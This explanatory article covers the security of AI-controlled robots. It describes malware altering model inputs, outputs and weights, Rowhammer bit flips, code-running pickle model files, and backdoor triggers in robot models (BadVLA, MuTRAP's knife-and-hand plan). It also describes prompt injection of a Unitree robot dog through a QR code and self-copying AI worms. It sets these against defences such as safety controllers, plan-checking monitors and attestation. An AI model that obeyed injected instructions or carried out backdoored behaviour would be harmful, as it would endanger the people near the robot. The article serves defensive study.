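A voltage fault affects only one start. At the next restart, the chip repeats the check correctly and should reject the altered software, unless somebody disturbs it again. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) used voltage faults to bypass all the start-up security of NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a chip in an older Autopilot computer and in Mercedes-Benz entertainment systems. They warn that an attacker could leave a small circuit inside the machine to repeat the attack during normal use. Removing the malware from storage would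 then not be enough, because the circuit would still be on the board.

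## Once malware is on the robot, can it change what the AI does?

Yes, and the malware usually doesn't have to alter the model to do it. Secure boot rarely covers the weights, settings or inference runtime, so what malware can change on a running robot depends on its permissions and how much its author knows about the software.

| Where malware interferes | Access it needs | What its author has to know | When the change takes effect |
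|---|---|---|---|
| The weights file on disk | Permission to write to the file | Its location and format; for a chosen behaviour, a great deal about the model | When the runtime next loads the file |
| The weights in memory | Root, or a hardware fault | Where the runtime keeps the weights | At once |
| The model's inputs | Permission to publish on the middleware or edit the instructions | Channel names and data formats | At once for sensor data, at the next reading for instructions |
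| The model's outputs | Permission to publish on the middleware | The format of motor commands | At once |
| The running program, by stopping it | Root, or the account that started the program | The program's name | At once |

Malware can sometimes change a weights file without root access. A developer who copies a model onto a G1's second computer usually owns that file, so malware running under the developer's account can replace it. The new model has to accept the same inputs and produce the same kind of outputs, or the runtime may reject it. The runtime normally works from a copy in memory, so the robot behaves as before until the runtime reloads the file.

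Changing the copy in memory is harder. Linux generally prevents programs from accessing each other's memory, although malware with root access can bypass this. The malware then has to find the right numbers among several gigabytes of data.

A model's inputs include camera frames, joint readings and, for a language model, standing instructions that accompany every request. These instructions are often plain text, so malware could delete a sentence telling the robot to keep away from people, and whoever wrote the malware would not need to understand the model. Faking sensor data takes more work, because the malware must also stop or alter the real camera program, which otherwise keeps publishing its own frames. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) estimates that corrupted sensor data can destabilise a four-legged robot in under 50 milliseconds.

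Malware that alters the model's outputs can make the robot do something different from what the model commanded, even though the model still works correctly. For example, an altered program can reverse the torque from the toy balancing model and speed up a fall.

Stopping a program takes even less skill. Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1's master service handles requests to start, stop and restart the other services. A robot may just stand and wait if its language model stops, but it falls over if its balance controller does. According to Sabouri, four-legged robots correct their balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, and a communication delay of 50 milliseconds can make a robot miss a step on the stairs. A 50-kilogram robot moving at 3 metres a second has 225 joules of kinetic energy, about as much as a 15-kilogram weight gains by falling 1.5 metres.

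### Why bypassing the model is usually easier

Unitree documents its joint commands for customers, so a programmer can learn from the manual how to bend the robot's knee. But a large robot model has billions of weights, and nobody can tell which movement an individual weight affects by looking at it.

Untargeted changes to the weights may also do nothing. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Flipping 300 randomly chosen bits in one model's weights made no clear difference to how often it completed its tasks. An attacker who wants a particular effect has to search for the right weights, usually with a complete copy of the model.

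Malware that replaces motor commands keeps working when the owner installs a better AI model, as long as the command format stays the same. The main difficulty is that the original program is still sending commands, and conflicting commands to the same motor can make the robot jerk or fall. So the malware has to stop the original program from sending commands or intercept them.

An attacker who alters the model's weights does not need to keep a malicious program running afterwards, so an engineer who checked only the running programs would find nothing unusual. Backdoored weights are even harder to notice because they make the model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears.

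### What changes when the middleware checks identities

By default, DDS lets any program join and exchange messages without proving its identity, according to *SROS2* (2022), a paper on the security tools for ROS 2, and *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025). ROS 2's security tools can turn on authentication, access control and encryption, according to *Robot Operating System 2* (2022). With authentication on, programs must prove their identity to each other before they can communicate.

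Malware on a connected laptop can then no longer move the robot just by publishing joint commands, unless it has a valid key.

Getting the keys is easier for malware already on the robot. The robot's own programs need them to communicate, so they have to be stored somewhere on the robot, and root can normally read them. Other accounts shouldn't be able to, although mistakes happen, such as the readable key on the G1-EDU.

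Malware may not need a key. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on a real Franka robot arm. The malware had ordinary user permissions and ran in the same environment as the robot's control software. It changed motor commands and sensor reports just before the control software passed them to the middleware. The middleware then signed and encrypted the false messages as usual, because they came from a program with a valid identity.

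The researchers ran a pick-and-place task 100 times with the ROS 2 protections on and 100 times with them off. In every run, the arm made the movements the attackers had chosen while the operator's screen showed the normal task. The malware did not steal any keys or modify the official ROS 2 files.

This is strong evidence that authentication cannot stop malware inside an approved program. But Shen and colleagues assumed that the victim had already installed an infected software package, so an attacker with only a cable would still have to find a way to get malware onto the robot. They counted about 4,400 ready-made ROS packages from outside the main verified publishers, with 7.6 million downloads in total. Robot developers evidently run a lot of software from strangers, though this does not mean that any of these packages are malicious.

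Access control can limit the damage even then. If the rules allow the speech program to publish sound but not joint commands, malware inside it can't move the legs without breaking into something else. But *Securing Swarms* (2025) cites research that found problems in ROS 2's access control.

### How much can one bit do?

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number. One bit gives the sign, five give the exponent and ten give the fraction. If the exponent bits represent the number e and the fraction bits represent f, the size of an ordinary weight is:

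2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1,024)

For a weight of 0.5, e is 14 (binary 01110) and f is 0, so the formula gives 2^−1. Flipping the top exponent bit changes 01110 to 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. If the model multiplies this weight by an input of 0.1, the result rises from 0.05 to about 3,277 and can outweigh all the other terms in the calculation. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead would change the weight only from 0.5 to about 0.5005.

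Malware with root access can write the new number into memory. Without root access, it can try Rowhammer, an attack that can change data the operating system doesn't allow a program to touch. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells, and rapidly accessing one row many thousands of times can disturb the charge in a nearby row until a bit flips.

#### GPUHammer

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card with 48 GB of memory. They found eight bits they could flip in the four sections of memory they tested, and tried four of those bits on five image-recognition models.

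Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight. One of these cut the models' average accuracy from 71 per cent to 0.08 per cent, no better than guessing among a thousand categories. The other two flips hit fraction bits and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The reported damage is the worst from 50 attempts on each model, which took about 30 minutes.

The attacker must be able to run programs on the same card as the model, but needs only ordinary user permissions. The attack also depended on how the software reused memory, and the researchers saw no bit flips on two other NVIDIA cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080. A robot whose model lost this much accuracy would probably be obviously broken and of little use to an attacker who wanted to control it.

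#### Error-correcting memory

The usual defence is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits with the data. On the A6000 it can correct one wrong bit in a small block and detect two. The card's owner has to turn it on, and in the GPUHammer tests it slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent.

Error correction now looks like a weaker defence. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more intense form of the attack that produced at least 72,000 bit flips per gigabyte on each of four NVIDIA cards, against about 16 in the GPUHammer tests. With error correction on, double flips crashed an A6000 about once an hour. Some double and triple flips also let the researchers gain root access to the computer that contained the card. Finding suitable bits took about four days, after which the attack took a few minutes at most.

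Root access is much more useful to an attacker than a ruined model, because malware with root can interfere at every point listed in the table. *GPUBreach* (2026) had already used bit flips in a graphics card's memory to gain higher privileges on the main processor. Error correction stopped that version of the attack but did not stop GPUThor.

It is unclear how much of this applies to robots. GPUThor reports no bit flips on the newer cards it tested, and it does not report testing a Jetson, which uses a different type of memory. But some robots run their models on a workstation, and the computer controlling the Franka arm in Shen and colleagues' laboratory had an A6000 GPU.

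#### Chosen flips in robot models

Bit flips do much more damage when an attacker searches for the most harmful bits to flip. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, three chosen flips reduced one robot model's success rate from 88 per cent to zero in 50 attempts. Some other designs needed 100 to 300 flips. In a test on recorded data, three chosen flips reversed the gripper command 99 per cent of the time while hardly changing the arm's movement.

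The team also tested a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl. It succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with the original weights, 16 of 20 after 100 random changes, and none of 20 after 100 chosen changes. The team made these changes in software, so the test shows how altered weights affect a robot, but not whether Rowhammer could alter them. Malware that can write to the weights file wouldn't need Rowhammer. Finding which changes to make would require a complete copy of the model, which is easy to get if the model is public or if the malware can send the file to its author.

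Gao and colleagues tried to make a model fail only when a chosen pattern was in view, but their changes ruined its normal behaviour too. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlipVLA*, managed it in simulation with 68 bit flips. One model failed every time a red mug was in view, and its success rate without any added object fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. An orange mug also partly triggered the failure, reducing success to 65 per cent in some positions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues needed complete knowledge of the model, and they did not produce the flips in a real robot's memory.

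### How long does the change last?

Once malware has changed something on the robot, how long the change lasts depends on where it is.

| Location | After a restart | After reinstalling the operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Gone | Gone |
| Disk | Still there | Gone if the installer overwrites that part of the disk |
| Firmware | Still there | Usually still there |

After a restart, the runtime reloads the weights from disk, so a change made to them only in memory is lost unless malware saved on the disk makes it again.

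Reinstalling the operating system may remove the malware but leave altered weights in place, because the installer may keep the part of the disk that holds the owner's models and settings. The owner may also restore an altered model from a backup, or reconnect the laptop that infected the robot. On a robot with two computers, reinstalling the operating system on one leaves the other unchanged.

Recovery mode can also help an owner clean the robot, because it doesn't rely on the infected operating system.

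Firmware is harder to clean because it can be stored on a separate chip, and cameras, network adapters and motor controllers may each have such a chip. Reinstalling Linux on the main computer normally doesn't change the firmware on these chips. Someone has to overwrite it on each chip with a good copy from the manufacturer, preferably without using software the malware might control, or replace the part.

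### Would the AI notice?

In most cases, the AI probably wouldn't notice the malware, because a model receives only its inputs and has no direct view of the software that runs it. If malware feeds the toy balancing model a false reading that the robot is upright and still, the model calculates a torque of zero, which would be correct if the reading were true. In Shen and colleagues' attack, the model controlling the arm kept planning from false reports that matched its own commands, while the real arm did something else.

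The model would also have trouble detecting changes to its weights. It has no memory of the old weights to compare with the new ones, and it would be using the altered weights to judge whether anything had changed. An operator could give a language model a tool for checking its own files, but the result would pass through the infected computer, where malware with root access could replace it with the one the model expected.

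The model has a better chance of detecting the malware if it changes only the model's outputs. The camera would still show the real arm, so a model that commanded a move to the left could receive images of a move to the right. A control model would typically try to correct the error, as it would if the arm had slipped. It would have no way to report an attack unless its designers had planned for this.

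A separate monitoring program can check information the model never receives, such as which programs are running, whether any files have changed, and whether the motors moved as the model commanded. It can also watch the count of corrected memory errors. A sudden rise may be a sign of Rowhammer, although GPUThor found that this counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

Monitoring a robot's sensor readings is not enough if malware can falsify them. Stuxnet fooled a controller with replayed readings. Years later, Shen and colleagues used false readings that included the small tremors of a real robot arm, and their attack succeeded against an AI-based detector 87 per cent of the time. They assumed that no independent, trusted sensor was monitoring the robot. A wall camera connected to a different computer could have shown that the arm was in the wrong place.

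If the monitor runs on the infected computer, malware with root can stop it or give it false information, so the monitor is more reliable on a separate machine that the robot can't control. *Securing Swarms* says there has been little work on detecting intrusions in ROS 2, partly because researchers have few recordings of attacks to learn from.

### Safety controllers

An independent safety controller limits what the robot can do, whatever the model or the malware commands. It is usually a small computer with its own software and sensors. Suppose it limits an arm to 0.25 metres a second and malware commands 2 metres a second. The controller measures the arm's speed and cuts the motor power when the arm exceeds the limit, without needing to detect the malware.

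This works only if the main computer cannot overrule it. Malware may get around the controller if:

- the "controller" is just another program on the main computer;
- the main computer can change the limits or install new firmware without someone at the controller approving it;
- the speed and force readings pass through the main computer first;
- the motors can receive commands by a route that the controller can't block.

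Surve and colleagues cite research on industrial robots in which changes to firmware or settings undermined basic safety properties. They recommend hard limits at the motor-control level and automatic recovery.

Being separate does not make a second computer a safety controller. Laflamme got root access to the G1's PC1, for example, so if the robot's only speed limit were in PC1's motion software, malware with that access could remove it.

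A safe stop is also harder for legged robots. An arm with brakes can hold its position when it loses power, and a wheeled robot can usually stop where it is. A humanoid that loses power mid-step may fall on someone, so its safety controller may have to keep it balanced long enough to sit or kneel. That requires more complicated software, which is harder to test and protect.

Limits on speed and force also don't prevent wrong movements that stay within those limits. For example, a safety controller that measures only speed and force wouldn't stop a robot arm from slowly and gently handing somebody the wrong medicine.

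## Could the harmful thing be a model file or an instruction instead of a program?

It could be either. Some model files contain code that runs as soon as a robot loads them, which makes them close to ordinary malware. Backdoored weights and malicious instructions contain no such code, so a scanner that looks for harmful programs would miss them, but they can still change what the robot does.

### Model files that run code

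Most AI developers work in the programming language Python, and pickle is Python's built-in way of saving data from a running program. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding that data, and some of the instructions call Python functions when the file is loaded. Whoever made the file chooses those functions and can include one that runs commands on the computer. The commands have the same permissions as the program that loaded the file, and they run before the model calculates anything.

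PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, traditionally saves weights as compressed pickle files. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs (2025) reported finding two malicious pickle files on Hugging Face that used a technique it named nullifAI. Code in each file connected to an outside server and gave the attacker a command line on the victim's computer. The code adapted to the operating system, so running Linux instead of Windows would have done little to protect a robot.

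Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, had not flagged either file. ReversingLabs thinks this was probably because the files used an unusual compression method, which also prevented PyTorch's normal loading function from opening them. The files looked more like a test of the attack method than a finished attack.

Both files also contained an error shortly after the malicious instructions. ReversingLabs tested the effect of such an error with a harmless file of its own. Picklescan gave a warning when the file was intact, but when one byte near the end was wrong, it stopped with an error message and did not report the dangerous function. The loader stopped at the same byte, but only after carrying out the instructions before it.

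Hugging Face removed the two models within a day of the report and changed Picklescan to deal with broken files. Picklescan also relies on a list of forbidden functions, and researchers at Checkmarx, another security company, found functions that could run code but were not on the list.

Similar files have appeared since. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a fake copy of a well-known language model that was downloaded 108 times in three days. None of the site's scanners had flagged it. It contained a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file and no real weights, so anyone who checked the size could have seen that something was wrong. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face, which hosts more than a million models, had hundreds of malicious ones. That is fewer than one in a thousand, though it counts only known cases.

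An attacker with a cable could use the same weakness. Suppose malware on a laptop can write to the folder where a robot keeps its models, but cannot start programs on the robot. It can still replace a pickle file, and the robot will run the attacker's code the next time it loads the model, perhaps hours after the cable was unplugged. McRee, who teaches for the security training organisation SANS, advises scanning every model just before putting it on a device, in case somebody has altered the stored copy.

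#### A format that holds only numbers

Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors, which contains only numbers and a description of them. For the toy balancing model, the file would have a short header with the names, type and position of the weights, followed by eight bytes that store 20 and 4. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a correctly written loader has nothing to run. Since version 2.6, PyTorch also refuses most function calls in a pickle file unless the user permits them.

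An attacker can exploit a badly written loader even with a file that contains no code. The file's header might give a record count so large that the loader miscalculates the memory it needs, reserves too little, and writes past the end of it. In 2024 programmers fixed errors of this kind in software that reads GGUF, a common format for running language models on small computers. In PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1, a flaw in strict mode (CVE-2025-32434) also let a malicious file run code.

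A safe format also doesn't protect against other files in the same download. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a page that imitated an OpenAI model and became one of the most popular on the site. The malware came from a separate script that users ran to load the model, and it stole data from Windows computers. The page showed more than 200,000 downloads, but HiddenLayer wrote in an earlier version of its report that somebody had probably inflated the number. This malware would not run on a G1, but it could steal a developer's robot passwords from the laptop that connects to one.

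### How a trigger gets into the weights

A valid safetensors file can contain backdoored weights, because the harm is in the numbers themselves. For example, an attacker could add a third input to the toy balancing model, equal to 1 when a red mug is in view and 0 otherwise, and give that input a weight of −8. Without the mug, the model calculates 20 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.50 − 8 × 0 = 4, as before. With the mug in view, the result is −4, and the ankle pushes the robot in the direction it is already falling.

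In a large model, no single weight corresponds to a mug. The attacker has to train the model on two kinds of example together, ordinary inputs with the right response and inputs containing the trigger with the harmful one. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of two errors:

total error = error on ordinary inputs + error on inputs with the trigger

For an input with the trigger, an "error" is any response other than the one the attacker wants. If the attacker left out the first term, the model could lose the ability to do its normal task, and the owner would soon notice.

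#### A car that turned left

In *From Prompt to Physical Action*, Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) trained four language models to control a small robot car and planted a backdoor using about 500 ordinary examples and 300 containing the trigger phrase "robot car". A backdoored model obeyed "Move the car forward" but turned left when the user wrote "Move the robot car forward".

On average, the car turned left in 83 per cent of the tests with the trigger, and the models followed more than 93 per cent of ordinary commands. An owner might easily use the trigger phrase, so the attack could work without the attacker present.

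Xie and Wei-Kocsis's first attempt failed. They had trained the models to write a false instruction in plain English, but when the software then requested a command in the robot's format, the models reverted to the user's original instruction. The backdoor worked only after they trained the models on the exact command format, so an attacker would have to know that format.

#### A robot arm and a red mug

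Language models that write commands are easier to train this way than models that turn camera images directly into movements. *BadVLA* (2025) reports that two simpler methods made such a model fail at every task, with or without the trigger. The method that worked trains the model in two stages.

In the first stage, the attacker trains only the part of the model that processes images. An untouched copy of the original serves as a reference, and the quantity to minimise is:

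change on ordinary images − α × difference made by the trigger

The number α sets how much the second part counts. Training makes the model process ordinary images as the original does, while an image with the trigger produces very different internal values. The similarity between the two sets of values fell from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. In the second stage, the attacker freezes this part of the model and trains the rest on ordinary images alone. Because the rest is never trained on the altered values, the arm starts normally when the trigger appears, then drifts off course and misses the object.

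The tests used a simulated arm, four sets of tasks and three triggers: a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. Without the trigger, the backdoored models completed 93 to 100 per cent of the tasks. With it, they completed none in ten of the twelve combinations of task set and trigger, and 5 per cent in the other two. The original model succeeded at least 93 per cent of the time with the same triggers in view, so the triggers alone did not cause the failures.

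In the *BadVLA* tests, training the model further on new tasks did not remove the backdoor. It restored the model's ordinary skills, but the attack still worked more than 90 per cent of the time on average.

The attack makes the robot fail but does not make it do anything the attacker has chosen. A failing arm can still drop or hit something, but these results are not evidence that a mug could make a robot carry out a plan.

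### MuTRAP and the toy hand

Researchers at Binghamton University in New York did make a robot carry out a plan. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes their attack on language models that turn a request such as "make coffee" into a list of steps. The robot in their scenario uses a general language model on somebody else's server. They left that model unchanged and altered only a soft prompt, a small set of trained numbers that the robot sends before each request to adapt the model to its job.

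Seven models were tested with two triggers each. When a trigger was present, the plans contained 97.3 to 100 per cent of the harmful steps, which were to find a knife, pick it up and cut a hand. Without a trigger, the models scored 99.4 to 100 per cent for leaving out these steps.

That second score does not mean the plans worked. In a household simulator, the five models tested completed 45 to 71 per cent of six simple tasks after the attack, and 37 to 69 per cent without it. An owner comparing these completion rates would have had no reason to suspect the altered version.

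The choice of triggers mattered when there were many. When the researchers picked ten triggers by hand or at random, one model also produced harmful plans for up to 71.6 per cent of requests containing some other odd word, so people would soon notice such an attack. When a search program chose the triggers, the figure fell to 2.5 per cent.

The team also ran an attacked planner on a real robot arm with a toy knife and a toy hand. When a request to cut an apple included the trigger, the robot cut the hand instead. The paper gives the trigger as the invented word "herical", but Patel (2026), in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*, and Van Wonderen (2026), in *How AI can hijack robots to attack users*, report it as the letters "CF", added to the end of the request. The test shows that a real arm can carry out such a plan, but the researchers do not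 say how many times they tried it.

#### Can a second model catch the bad plan?

The same group built a defence, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), in which another language model checks the plan before the robot acts. It is meant to catch harmful plans whose steps look harmless one at a time. For example, throwing away a cardboard box is harmful if the robot put somebody's medicine in it six steps earlier. PROTEA removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, then checks each step while keeping a record of where everything is.

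Patel notes that the university's announcement gave no detection rate, but the paper gives one. The paper compares PROTEA with showing the judge the whole plan at once.

| Judge | Harmful plans caught, whole plan at once | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | Alarms that were correct, whole plan at once | Alarms that were correct, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
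| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

The simpler check worked better for these models. PROTEA caught about as many harmful plans but raised more false alarms, partly because a model that is shown one step at a time flags harmless steps, such as a robot walking towards a bin. PROTEA helped three other models, two of which had caught only about half of the harmful plans without it. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

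A smaller share of alarms would also be correct in a real home than in the test, because nearly all the plans there would be harmless. When Xie and Wei-Kocsis added a checking model to their robot car, the attack's success rate fell from 83 to about 20 per cent, but the delay before each movement rose from less than a second to eight or nine seconds. Neither defence suits a model like the one in *BadVLA*, which produces movements directly, without a written plan to check.

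### Copying is quick, but the training has to come first

A complete set of weights can take minutes to copy, but an adapter, a small add-on file that changes how a larger model behaves, takes far less time. Xie and Wei-Kocsis used LoRA, the usual kind of adapter, for their backdoor.

A large model stores its weights in big tables. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA keeps those numbers fixed and adds the product of two smaller tables to them. If one has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and the other has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, the two contain 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many as the original.

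MuTRAP's soft prompt is also very small. It takes the place of 64 tokens, the pieces of words that a language model reads. Llama-2-7B, one of the models tested, represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, the soft prompt is about half a megabyte, compared with about 14 gigabytes for the model. An older USB connection could copy the soft prompt in roughly a hundredth of a second.

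All of the preparation has to happen before the connection. Al Nahian and colleagues first ran a separate stage of training to find good triggers, then trained on 5,000 examples, going through them 20 times on a powerful graphics card. The result works only with the model it was made for, so the attacker has to find out in advance which model the robot uses.

In the Binghamton team's scenario, the attacker supplies the training data or does the training, and the robot's owner willingly installs the resulting model, so the attack doesn't require a cable. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, told reporters that this is realistic because many robot companies use models that others have trained. An attacker who gained write access over a cable could achieve the same result by replacing the model file, unless the robot checks the file's digital signature.

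### Instructions that come from the wrong person

Prompt injection requires no training. A language model receives its owner's orders and its information about the world in much the same form, as a series of tokens, and can't reliably tell which parts to obey. If a robot reads a sign that contains an order, the model may treat the order as its own task.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 demonstrated an attack on a Unitree Go2 robot dog with spoken and visual instructions. The team used only the robot's own camera and microphone, according to the Russian news report *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026). Phrases spoken nearby could make the robot behave more aggressively. A QR code instructed it to find a person in black shoes, run up to them and jump, and its behaviour changed noticeably after it read the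 code.

The tests used two of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER models, so the results may not apply to a Go2 running a different model. Antipov gives no success rates. BT6 also says the robot's firmware includes a skill named attack_people and a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. If so, an injected instruction would only have to get the model to choose an existing function, without describing an attack in detail.

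Attacks using written text work on other machines too. Tognetti (2026) reports on CHAI, a method of attacking embodied AI with text in its surroundings, and says the researchers who created it still hope to develop defences.

An injected instruction can also lead to ordinary malware. If the model is allowed to run commands on the robot, an instruction can make it download and start a program. Qu, Xu and Xiao, for example, gained root access through prompt injection.

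#### Can an instruction stay in the robot?

An instruction does not change the weights of the model that processes it. It stays only in the model's context, the text the model is currently processing, which the robot's software normally discards at the end of a session. BT6 found that an earlier instruction could make the robot ignore, delay or reinterpret later commands, but Antipov does not say whether the effect survived a restart.

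An instruction could survive if the software saves the text and shows it to the model again. For example, some AI agents keep notes about their owners' preferences or summaries of past conversations. A false note that the owner wants the robot to ignore the stop command could then affect every later session. An instruction saved in a log has the same effect only if a model reads the log. An engineer who gives the log to another AI for analysis could therefore expose that AI to the instruction.

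An attacker with a cable might not need the flaw that Laflamme found in the G1's chatbot upload, because an ordinary text file containing a malicious instruction could be enough if the chatbot reads it later. Nobody has reported testing this on a G1.

Restarting the robot or reinstalling its software would not help if the instruction is on a wall, because the robot would read it again the next time it passed.

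#### A prompt that copies itself

In *Here Comes the AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) created instructions that spread from one AI system to another without anyone having to click on anything. They tested email assistants that search old messages for useful information before writing a reply. The attackers' message contained an instruction to do something harmful, such as revealing private data, and to repeat the whole instruction in the reply. The assistant of the person who received that reply then saved it, and when it later used the saved message to write to somebody else, the process could start again.

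The researchers used their own test systems, none of which was a robot, and models that are now more than two years old. The same thing could happen in a group of robots only if their models read text written by other robots' models. Shared notes about tasks might carry the harmful instruction, but joint commands and sensor readings would not, because they are numbers.

Whether a harmful prompt spreads depends on how many robots receive each copy and what fraction of them obey it. If each affected robot sends the prompt to five others and one in ten obeys, each round affects half as many robots as the last, and the prompt dies out. If four in ten obey, the number of newly affected robots doubles each round.

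### Which of these is a virus?

A malicious pickle file comes closest to being a virus. The code inside it could add itself to every other pickle file it finds, and developers would then spread it by sharing their models. The two files that ReversingLabs found did not do this, so they were malware but not viruses in the strict sense.

Backdoored weights are not a virus, and neither is an instruction on a sign. The weights cannot copy themselves, so somebody has to install them on each robot. Al Nahian and colleagues call their attack a trojan, the usual word for something harmful inside something the victim wanted, and that fits the weights much better.

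A self-copying prompt is harder to classify. It isn't a program in the ordinary sense, but it copies itself and depends on a model to carry it out, much as a virus depends on the program it has infected. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi call theirs a worm. Removing such a prompt from a group of robots could be harder than deleting an infected file, because after an engineer clears one robot's memory, that robot could pick up the prompt again from the next robot it exchanges notes with.

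## How do engineers check that a system has not been modified?

Anything that survives a restart must be stored on the robot, whether it is a program, a set of backdoored weights or a note containing a malicious instruction. Engineers look for it by comparing what is on the robot with something they already trust. The simplest comparison takes a few minutes and needs only a laptop. Stronger ones depend on hardware that the manufacturer must set up before selling the robot.

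### Comparing files with a trusted list

To check a whole robot, an engineer needs a list of the hashes of every program, settings file and weights file, made when the robot was new and kept on a different computer. The engineer computes the hashes again and compares them with the list. On a G1, this means reading up to 32 GB, which takes 160 seconds at 200 MB a second. The check must also look for new files, because malware can be in an extra file that Linux runs at start-up, with every original file unchanged.

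An owner without such a list can compute one from the manufacturer's installation files. The owner can also compare the robot with another of the same model and software version, but this doesn't work if the same laptop has infected both.

Some files change in ordinary use, such as logs, maps and the notes that an AI agent keeps about its owner. Engineers can't check these against a fixed list, so somebody has to read or delete them. A malicious instruction meant for a robot's chatbot would probably be in one of these files.

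The comparison should run on another machine because malware with root access can interfere with a check run on the machine it has infected. It could replace the program that computes the hashes or edit the list. It could also change the kernel so that any program opening an altered file receives the original contents. Stuxnet similarly hid its code from engineers who read back a controller's program. Malware that hides inside the operating system like this is called a rootkit. RidgeRun's *Measured Boot and Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA)*, a guide from an embedded-software company, notes that a rootkit may be active before the checking program starts.

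Checking the robot's files from another machine can fail if that machine requests them through the robot's own operating system, because an infected kernel can send clean copies in place of the modified files. The engineer has to read the storage without using that operating system, or get evidence from the hardware about which operating system is running.

### Measured boot

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) can provide evidence of whether a system has been modified. It is a security component, often a separate chip, that holds secret keys and registers, small storage locations that ordinary software cannot overwrite. In measured boot, each stage of the start-up computes a hash of the next stage and sends it to the TPM before running that stage. Unlike secure boot, which stops the machine when a signature is wrong, measured boot lets it start and keeps a record, so it suits a developer's robot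 whose owner installs their own operating system.

A restart sets the register back to a fixed value, usually zero. After that, software can only extend it. The TPM takes the old value, puts the hash of the new component after it, and hashes the two together:

new = H(old followed by H(component))

In a toy version, each component is a four-digit number, and H divides a number by 97 and keeps the remainder as two digits. The bootloader is 1234, the UEFI firmware is 5678 and the kernel is 9050, so their hashes are 70, 52 and 29. The register starts at 00. At each step, the next hash is appended to the register's value, and H of the result becomes the new value. The bootloader's hash makes 0070, which H reduces to 70. UEFI's hash then makes 7052, which gives 68, and the kernel's hash makes 6829, which gives the final value of 39.

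Suppose an attacker now changes UEFI from 5678 to 5679.

| Component | Original hash | Register afterwards | Hash with UEFI altered | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| UEFI | 52 | 68 | 53 | 69 |
| Kernel | 29 | 39 | 29 | 42 |

The kernel is identical in both cases, but the register ends at 42 instead of 39. The altered UEFI cannot remove its own hash, because the bootloader recorded it before running UEFI. It could send a false hash for the kernel, and in the toy version this would work. Sending 26 instead of 29 gives 6926, which leaves a remainder of 39 again, and anyone could find 26 by trying all 97 possibilities. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen one.

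On NVIDIA's Jetson computers, the earliest start-up stages run before the TPM is ready. According to NVIDIA's *fTPM Boot Flow*, these stages save their hashes in a log, and the start-up software later extends the registers from that log. The final register value shows only that something changed, but an engineer can use the log to find out what. The engineer repeats the calculation from the log, confirms that the result matches the register, and then looks for the component with a new hash. If malware edits the log, the result no longer matches the register.

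A TPM has 24 registers, so different ones can cover different parts of the start-up. On a Jetson, the register PCR0 covers NVIDIA's early start-up software and the UEFI program. UEFI then records later steps and settings in other registers. NVIDIA's *Device-Side Operations* describes a program that computes the expected PCR0 value from the installation files, so an engineer does not need a clean robot to find it. For the other registers, the engineer can save the log from a robot known to be clean.

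These records can stop before the software that matters most on an embodied AI. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can continue them by hashing each program before it runs and, if the manufacturer configures it to, data files such as the weights. Programs don't always start in the same order, so the register that combines these hashes has no single correct final value. The checker has to compare every hash in the log against a list of approved files.

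### Attestation

An engineer could read the register and see whether it contains 39, but malware in control of the operating system could display 39 whatever the TPM holds. In attestation, the TPM signs the value, so that software between the TPM and the engineer cannot change it unnoticed. With the toy numbers, it works like this:

1. The checking computer picks a random number, say 7141, and sends it to the robot.
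2. The TPM puts 7141 together with the register's value, 42, and signs both with a secret key that stays inside the TPM.
3. The checking computer verifies the signature and confirms that the report contains 7141. It then compares 42 with the expected 39, and the robot fails.

The random number stops malware from replaying an old report. A genuine report from before the infection would have the value 39 and a valid signature, but it would contain an earlier random number. IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft from the body that writes internet standards, describes the same purpose of showing that the robot produced its evidence for the current request.

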